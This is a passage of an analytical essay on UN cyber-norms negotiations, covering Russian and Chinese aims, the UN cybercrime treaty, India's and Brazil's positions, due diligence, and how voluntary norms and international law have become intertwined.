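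Sukumar and colleagues argue that Russia cares less about the legal form of a commitment than about the number of forums where other powers can check the United States. Russia seeks a multipolar world as a matter of doctrine, and each international body that negotiates rules serves that aim, whether or not the rules are binding. A former chief Russian negotiator in the GGE argued that its norms should count as rules, since people judge wine "by the drink, not the bottle".

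China's reasons were somewhat different. It tries to change the international order from inside existing institutions. In cyber forums it could resist standards that the United States set alone and win support from other countries for "cyber-sovereignty", its doctrine that governments should have more power over the internet. It also saw that informal norms could influence later rules.

Some of this is persuasive. When Russia created the OEWG, it argued that a body open to every UN member should have the power to rewrite existing norms, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021). Russia was basing an informal body's authority on its membership. China has taken a similar position in the Global Mechanism. In another United Nations transcript from July 2026, its delegate says that conclusions become important to global rules only when all countries can accept them.

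But Russia's continued requests for a treaty suggest that the legal form of cyber rules matters. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), from the Russian association NAIIS, reports that Russia was still asking for one in July 2026. The United States was still refusing. In March it had declared that it would not support any change that created new binding obligations, according to Digital Watch's *2nd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026).

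A simpler explanation is that Russia accepted the best deal it could get. Sukumar and colleagues themselves describe how other states bargained its treaty proposals down to a forum that would "examine relevant international concepts". Joining carried little risk, because Russia could block any report it disliked. The remark about wine may also have been a diplomat's way of praising a second-best result. The broader ideas about multipolarity are more useful for explaining why Russia and China stayed for two decades and helped to build new forums.

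### The cybercrime treaty

Russia eventually got a binding UN treaty, though on cybercrime. The General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 2019 after a long Russian campaign, and states agreed on a text in August 2024. In *Back to the territorial state*, Sukumar and Basu (2024) argue that Russia and China tried to use the treaty to change how states govern cyberspace as a whole.

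They compared six documents: Russia's 2021 draft, China's first suggestions, two joint papers from 2022, and two versions of the chair's text from 2023. The 2023 texts are especially useful because marked edits show which state wanted each change. They also reviewed recorded speeches, but could not include the closed working groups, which left no public record. Their material stops almost a year before the final deal.

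Several proposals would have restricted Western intelligence and military operations. Russia wanted every party to make it a crime to create software that could destroy, block or copy information in critical information infrastructure, the networks on which vital services depend. Because spies copy data, this would have affected espionage, which the GGEs had kept off their agenda. China separately proposed that states should not bypass security measures to collect data stored abroad.

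Other proposals would have given governments more power over companies and users. Russia claimed jurisdiction over acts abroad that had effects at home. It also opposed a clause that let states refuse to help prosecute political offences, and tried to delete the human rights safeguards. Both countries wanted to make it a crime to provide a digital service with the intent that others use it for an offence. Sukumar and Basu warn that this could severely restrict secure messaging and virtual private networks, which hide a user's traffic.

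Russia pushed harder than China. After the chair removed the infrastructure offence from the September 2023 draft, Russia tried to restore it without China's support. Sukumar and Basu suggest that China preferred a modest treaty to none because it has more to lose economically from disorder online. They add that American agencies suspect the Chinese military of breaking into US infrastructure, which would make the offence awkward for China.

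This is much better evidence than Sukumar had for his claims about motives in 2017, because anyone can check the texts. But it shows what the two governments asked for more clearly than why they asked for it. Sukumar and Basu think that geopolitical aims outweighed narrow domestic ones, and cite official rhetoric such as China's phrase "empire of hacking". But both governments already police online speech at home, which may be enough to explain why they want broad content offences and easy access to evidence abroad.

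Sukumar and Basu also appear to be mistaken in writing that the proposals "criminalise only the conduct of states", so that Russia and China could go on using private hackers. The Russian text required each party to create offences in its domestic criminal law, which would normally apply to private hackers too. Russia may have expected never to enforce such a law against its own proxies, but then the gap would be in enforcement rather than in the text.

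Few governments supported Russia and China. Five, including Iran, Egypt and Venezuela, backed the infrastructure offence in September 2023. Sukumar and Basu list responses on seven issues. Among the swing states, Brazil opposed Russian and Chinese positions on three of these issues and South Africa on one. India is not listed on either side on any of the seven.

### Whether "swing state" describes a strategy

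Sukumar and his co-authors use the term "swing states" in two ways. They call these states "a grouping only by default", which describes what its members are not. But they also write that these states can choose sides in each negotiation and "play the powers off against each other", which would be a strategy. They warn that inconsistent states may lose credibility and find it harder to form alliances.

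India does not obviously play the powers off against each other. There is little sign that it has asked for anything in return for its support. The nearest thing to a reward is the portal, which India is paying for itself.

Basu prefers the phrase "ideological agnosticism" and thinks the approach has benefits. Because India had not committed to either camp, it could move against Chinese suppliers in its 5G trials after the 2020 border clash for purely practical reasons. But he also writes that the government has done little to develop a common line on cyber norms, since it gives the talks low priority and few Indian companies or campaigners press it to do more. Devanny and Laudrain leave open whether the ambiguity of India's cyber doctrine is a "bug" or a "feature", and they find several views within the government on whether binding rules are desirable. India's silence may well reflect a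 decision to give the subject little effort more than a plan to influence the rules, and the government may never have decided what it thinks the law should be.

Brazilian diplomats reject the "swing state" label for their country. According to EU Cyber Direct, they describe Brazil as a broker or "strategic bridge-builder" that balances between the camps to keep its foreign policy independent. Brazil's record partly supports this flattering description. It has chaired two GGEs, where it focused on attribution, the right to respond and the role of civilians in cyber conflict. It supports a binding instrument against militarisation in the medium to long term, which brings it closer to Russia and China. Yet in the last OEWG it sided with the United States and Italy, who wanted the final report to acknowledge that states already use ICTs in conflicts. Samuel lists Indonesia, another swing state,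 on the opposite side with China, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan.

Brazil thus takes positions that vary by issue, while India more often avoids taking one. EU Cyber Direct calls India a bridge-builder as well, but India passed up an early chance to act as one. Before the 2016–2017 group met, Russia reportedly offered to make India the group's co-chair. Indian officials declined, "wisely" in Sukumar's view.

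## Whether voluntary norms achieve more than statements of law

Sukumar's main lesson from the 2017 breakdown was that states do more for order in cyberspace by codifying norms than by endorsing legal principles. Sukumar argued that norms "enable states to perform their legal obligations diligently". For example, a government may accept that it must not knowingly let attackers use its territory, yet be unsure whether it has to search its networks or only respond to complaints. A detailed norm might settle that question, but affirming the principle again would not.

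### What became of the four lost gains

Sukumar listed four gains that the group had made before it deadlocked, and said two negotiators had confirmed them. The UN never published the group's draft, so outsiders cannot compare its wording with later texts, but they can look for the same subjects in two UN reports that states later adopted by consensus, the *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) and the *Final report of the open-ended working group on security* (2025).

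The first gain was a shared understanding of "knowingly". The 2015 norm about wrongful cyber operations from a state's own soil uses the word, but that year's experts did not explain it. Sukumar doesn't say what meaning the 2017 group chose. The 2021 experts wrote that the norm applies once a state is aware of such an operation or receives good-faith notice of one, and that the state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to investigate and end the operation. They added that a state need not monitor everything on its networks, and that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it. In 2025, states repeated the norm and called for more discussion, without defining knowledge further.

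The second was an agreement to act against the spread of malicious tools. The 2021 experts suggested certifying products, banning hidden functions and curbing the commercial trade in software vulnerabilities. By 2025, states also worried about the growing market for ready-made intrusion tools, and proposed steps to keep their sale and use within international law. But they insisted that these steps should not stop states, especially developing ones, from obtaining tools for lawful purposes. Sukumar had advised India in 2016 to resist controls on technology transfers, so he might have welcomed that caveat.

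The third was a curb on offensive operations by private companies against third parties, including those abroad. A hacked bank, for example, might break into a server in another country to delete its stolen data. Neither later report includes an express curb of this kind among its norms. In the closest passage, the experts behind the 2021 report wrote that a state should not permit non-state actors to commit internationally wrongful acts from its territory. Lawyers generally use "internationally wrongful acts" for acts attributable to states, so the passage may not cover a bank acting alone.

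The fourth was near-agreement that attacks on critical functions of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, are unacceptable. The 2021 experts did not name the system, but they gave "technical infrastructure essential to the general availability or integrity of the Internet" as an example of critical infrastructure, and the system clearly fits that description. States expressed concern about attacks on such infrastructure again in 2025, and mentioned undersea cables. The protection is still incomplete because the infrastructure norm covers only activity that already breaches international law.

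States therefore recovered most of the substance of three gains within four years, but the curb on private operations is still missing. They also made progress on the law. The 2021 experts accepted that international humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". This answered Cuba's 2017 complaint. Cuba was not a member of the 2021 group, but Russia and China were. The 2025 report, which needed the agreement of every participating state, quotes the whole passage. The 2021 experts still did not name self-defence or countermeasures.

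Just Security praises the 2021 experts for recognising that large advances on law were unlikely and focusing on norms. They gave norms 54 numbered paragraphs and international law five, roughly the priority Sukumar had recommended. But their success also weakens the argument of his 2017 article, because most of the gains were delayed rather than lost, and states got detailed norms and a disputed statement of law in the same document.

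### What a state can be said to know

*‘Responsibility to Detect?’*, a conference paper on automated threat detection by Sukumar (2022), shows how much can depend on the word "knowingly". The word comes from binding law. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers distinguish between actual knowledge and constructive knowledge, which is what a state should have known.

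Suppose the criminal gang in State A hijacks thousands of home routers there and uses them a month later to attack State B's power grid. In the first weeks, A might notice odd traffic but could not tell whom the gang meant to attack. Once the attack begins and B sends credible evidence, A has actual knowledge. By then, A may be unable to stop the attack without disrupting its own networks, so it can argue that B is asking for an unreasonable effort. B could reply that A should have known earlier, but that would be very hard to prove.

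Sukumar thinks automated detection could narrow this gap. The systems he describes collect security records from cloud services, routers and applications. Machine-learning programs search the records for unusual behaviour and warn administrators in real time. His main example is ASTRID, a pilot project with European Union support. A government could require operators to install such a system, or connect private systems to its national emergency response team. A might then learn about the hijacked routers before the attack, and perhaps identify the target.

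Sukumar argues that this would raise the standard of care that states owe each other. The International Law Commission has said that due diligence requires states to keep up with technological change, so the steps that count as reasonable can become more demanding. A duty to stop attacks already under way could grow into a duty to prevent them.

The paper acknowledges serious drawbacks. Attackers could corrupt the data that trains the detection programs, repressive governments could use due diligence as an excuse for surveillance, and developing countries may be unable to afford the systems or may face export controls.

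If a state is responsible only for attacks it detects, it also has a reason not to install detection systems. A constructive knowledge standard would remove that incentive, but might hold poor states responsible for attacks they had no means of detecting. The experts said in 2021 that states need not monitor all activity, which also makes a broad duty to detect harder to defend. Singapore, a major transit point for data, has asked how much knowledge a due diligence rule would require. The Netherlands, another transit point, says such a rule already exists.

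### How norms took on legal meaning

In the 2022 paper, Sukumar uses guidance on a voluntary norm as evidence that states are moving towards a binding duty. Two years later, Sukumar and colleagues described more generally how norms and law become mixed in this way.

When diplomats draft norms, they borrow terms such as "internationally wrongful acts" from international law, so a norm also becomes an interpretation of existing rules. The United States and its partners hold that existing law is sufficient, and legal wording in the norms supports that position. Russia and China are less keen to affirm existing law, but legal wording raises the status of the UN talks and lets them assert the rules that suit them.

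The GGE's habits reinforced the mixture. Since 2013, its reports have put "norms, rules and principles" together in one section. Negotiators call the accumulated norms an "acquis", meaning a settled body of commitments that nobody should reopen, and so treat them rather like precedents. Other organisations then copied the approach. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a body of experts and former officials, had international lawyers help draft and vet some of its nine voluntary norms. Working groups of the Paris Call, a French-led initiative of states, companies and campaigners, added what resembled legal memos to their commentaries. Former diplomats who moved to commissions, think tanks and technology companies may have helped spread these habits.

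By the end of this process, a state that supports a norm may also be signalling how it interprets the law. Sukumar and his co-authors expect states to comply better with norms that acquire legal meaning, but they present this as a theory for others to test.

The point about a single section needs qualifying. Akande, Coco and de Souza Dias (2022) point out in *Drawing the Cyber Baseline* that the 2015 and 2021 reports also have a separate section on how international law applies. The experts thus used legal terms in the norms while formally keeping norms and law apart.

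Some governments have used that separation to argue that a norm is evidence against a legal duty. Britain has said that because states called due diligence a non-binding norm, there is not yet enough state practice to establish a specific binding rule for cyberspace. Israel's deputy attorney general gave a similar reason for seeing "wisdom" in placing it among the norms. Akande and colleagues reply that a political recommendation cannot cancel a legal obligation. The infrastructure norm asks states not to do certain things that international law already forbids, and they argue that this would make no sense if norms cancelled legal obligations. In 2025, states reaffirmed that norms do not replace or alter their legal obligations.

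This reply works if a general duty of due diligence already covers cyberspace, as Akande and colleagues believe. It is weaker against a government that thinks state practice has yet to establish the duty in cyberspace. Such a government can cite the norm as proof that states chose a weaker commitment. Sukumar did not consider this drawback in 2017. Writing a norm first may help a legal rule emerge, but states may also use the norm to argue for delaying one.

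Sukumar's book *Ruling by Norms* (2026), which Brill scheduled for publication in August, also examines the relationship between norms and law. He interviewed 67 diplomats, lawyers and technical experts and spent nine months observing cybersecurity negotiations. According to the publisher's summary, drafting norms became intertwined with applying existing law over two decades. Technical experts who worked on norms therefore gained a direct part in creating and interpreting international law, which Sukumar calls "creeping expertise". The book's topics include countermeasures, election hacking, due diligence and the protection of core internet infrastructure.

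His earlier paper on detection suggests how this could happen. Once the meaning of "knowingly" depends on what a monitoring system can detect, a diplomat needs an engineer to explain what the norm requires. The interviews and observation also provide much broader evidence than the two negotiators he relied on in 2017. It is harder to tell whether experts changed a government's legal view or supplied technical arguments for a view it already held.

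### Whether the later work undercuts the 2017 argument

If a norm also interprets the law, states have some of the same reasons to fight over it as over draft paragraph 34, which undercuts the sharp contrast Sukumar drew in 2017. His 2022 paper describes such a fight in the first OEWG. Early drafts of its report said that states should stop non-state actors working under a state's instruction or control from using their territory for wrongful acts. This would have left out independent criminals. Germany and the Netherlands were among the critics. States did not reach consensus on the text, so it went into a separate summary by the chair. The dispute was partly about the scope of a legal duty, although the drafts set out what states "should" do.

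A more modest version of his argument still holds. Even in 2017, he valued norms largely because they help states carry out their legal obligations, and he told opponents of the legal text that governments increasingly wanted predictable rules. His later work helps explain why norms may be easier to agree on. A government can accept a voluntary norm without conceding that the law requires the same conduct, while its rivals read the norm as support for their legal view. Sukumar and colleagues call this a "non-discussion" of lawful behaviour under the guise of informal cooperation.

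The voluntary norms mostly describe what states should do or avoid, so they can clarify many duties. But the 2017 dispute was largely about how a victim may respond, and the breach of a norm gives the victim no right to take countermeasures. Norms are therefore a poor substitute for agreement on self-defence or countermeasures.

### How his forecasts turned out

Sukumar ended his 2017 article by saying that the discussion "must now shift to a new platform". He was recommending this more than predicting it, and he did not say what the platform should look like. States created one in the OEWG, but they also revived the GGE, so the old forum produced another report before the new one replaced it. UNIDIR's *Analysing the Open-Ended Working Group on security* describes the launch of the Global Mechanism as the move from temporary negotiations to a permanent forum.

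States still disagree over a treaty, humanitarian law and self-defence, as the new forum's first plenary in July 2026 showed. The 2025 report left the forum to finish a voluntary checklist for putting the norms into practice and to consider whether states need new norms.

His clearest prediction was that the failure would "likely spur states to articulate their own national cyber doctrines". According to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), 37 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace by October 2026. The European Union's higher figure also counts collective positions. The number supports his prediction, although about four-fifths of UN members still had no position of their own. It is less clear that the failure caused states to publish them. The General Assembly asked members of the sixth GGE for national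 contributions on the law, so the revived UN process itself prompted some of the positions.

Sukumar also expected bilateral or regional efforts to "legalize" cyber norms. The common positions of the African Union and the European Union partly fit that expectation, but they set out how groups of states interpret existing law and do not make voluntary norms binding.

Henriksen made similar predictions in an article he completed in November 2018, but was more pessimistic about the UN. He thought the failure had probably halted serious global efforts to agree on detailed rules for the foreseeable future. He expected states to turn to like-minded partners and thought regions might develop competing "silos" of norms. He also expected more national legal statements and a larger role for companies, researchers and other non-state actors.

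Henriksen was right about the statements and largely right about the non-state actors. He was also right that states would not soon agree on a uniform legal regime, since they still dispute basic questions such as due diligence. But the General Assembly set up two new groups within weeks of his finishing the article. Having two forums was a kind of fragmentation, yet both groups reached consensus in 2021 and endorsed the same earlier norms. Henriksen seems to have underestimated how much states would value a global forum even if they could not settle their main legal differences there.

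Sukumar's later account of the failure's effects also has a timing problem. He and his colleagues write that the collapse prompted the Dutch government to promote the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace and the French government to promote the Paris Call. That is plausible for the Paris Call, which dates from 2018. But the Global Commission appears to have been launched before the talks broke down in June 2017, so the collapse may have made it more prominent but could not have caused its creation. Microsoft had also proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in February 2017, so private diplomacy was growing before the GGE failed.

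### Whether norms have restrained states

A critic could accept everything Sukumar says about how norms are drafted and still object that states ignore them. Much in the UN's own reports supports this objection. The 2021 experts found that malicious incidents had increased in "scope, scale, severity and sophistication". In 2025, states called the continuing increase "a very disturbing trend" and noted that ICTs had already been used in conflicts in several regions.

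Sukumar and colleagues largely concede the point, writing that anecdotal evidence of worsening cyber operations calls the effectiveness of the negotiations into question. They then turn to a different problem, why states keep taking part. They come closest to a reply when they suggest that compliance will improve as norms acquire legal meaning, but they offer no measurements to support this.

The objection is less damaging to the comparison between norms and law than it first appears, because attacks also increased after states agreed in 2013 that international law applies to cyberspace. To show that norms work better or worse than legal statements, researchers would need evidence of operations that governments abandoned or limited because of one or the other. Governments rarely disclose such decisions. Attacks might also have increased even faster without the norms, but there is no good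 way to check.

The practical measures that accompany the norms are easier to assess. In 2017, Sukumar counted information-sharing channels among the group's achievements. The second OEWG later set up a global directory of government contacts. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) lists the directory among the OEWG's institutional innovations. States practised using it in simulation exercises in March 2025. If the gang attacks B's grid, B can use the directory to find and warn an official in A, without first agreeing with A on the law of countermeasures. The warning also makes it harder for A to claim later that it did not know about the attack.

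Progress on carrying out the norms has been slower. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, welcomes the 2025 agreement but says it falls short on implementation, with "meaningful language watered down". The checklist, which was meant to turn the norms into specific national measures, was still unfinished when the OEWG closed. Sukumar had hoped norms would be easier to put into practice than legal principles, but states have found it much easier to restate the norms than to agree on what each government should do.
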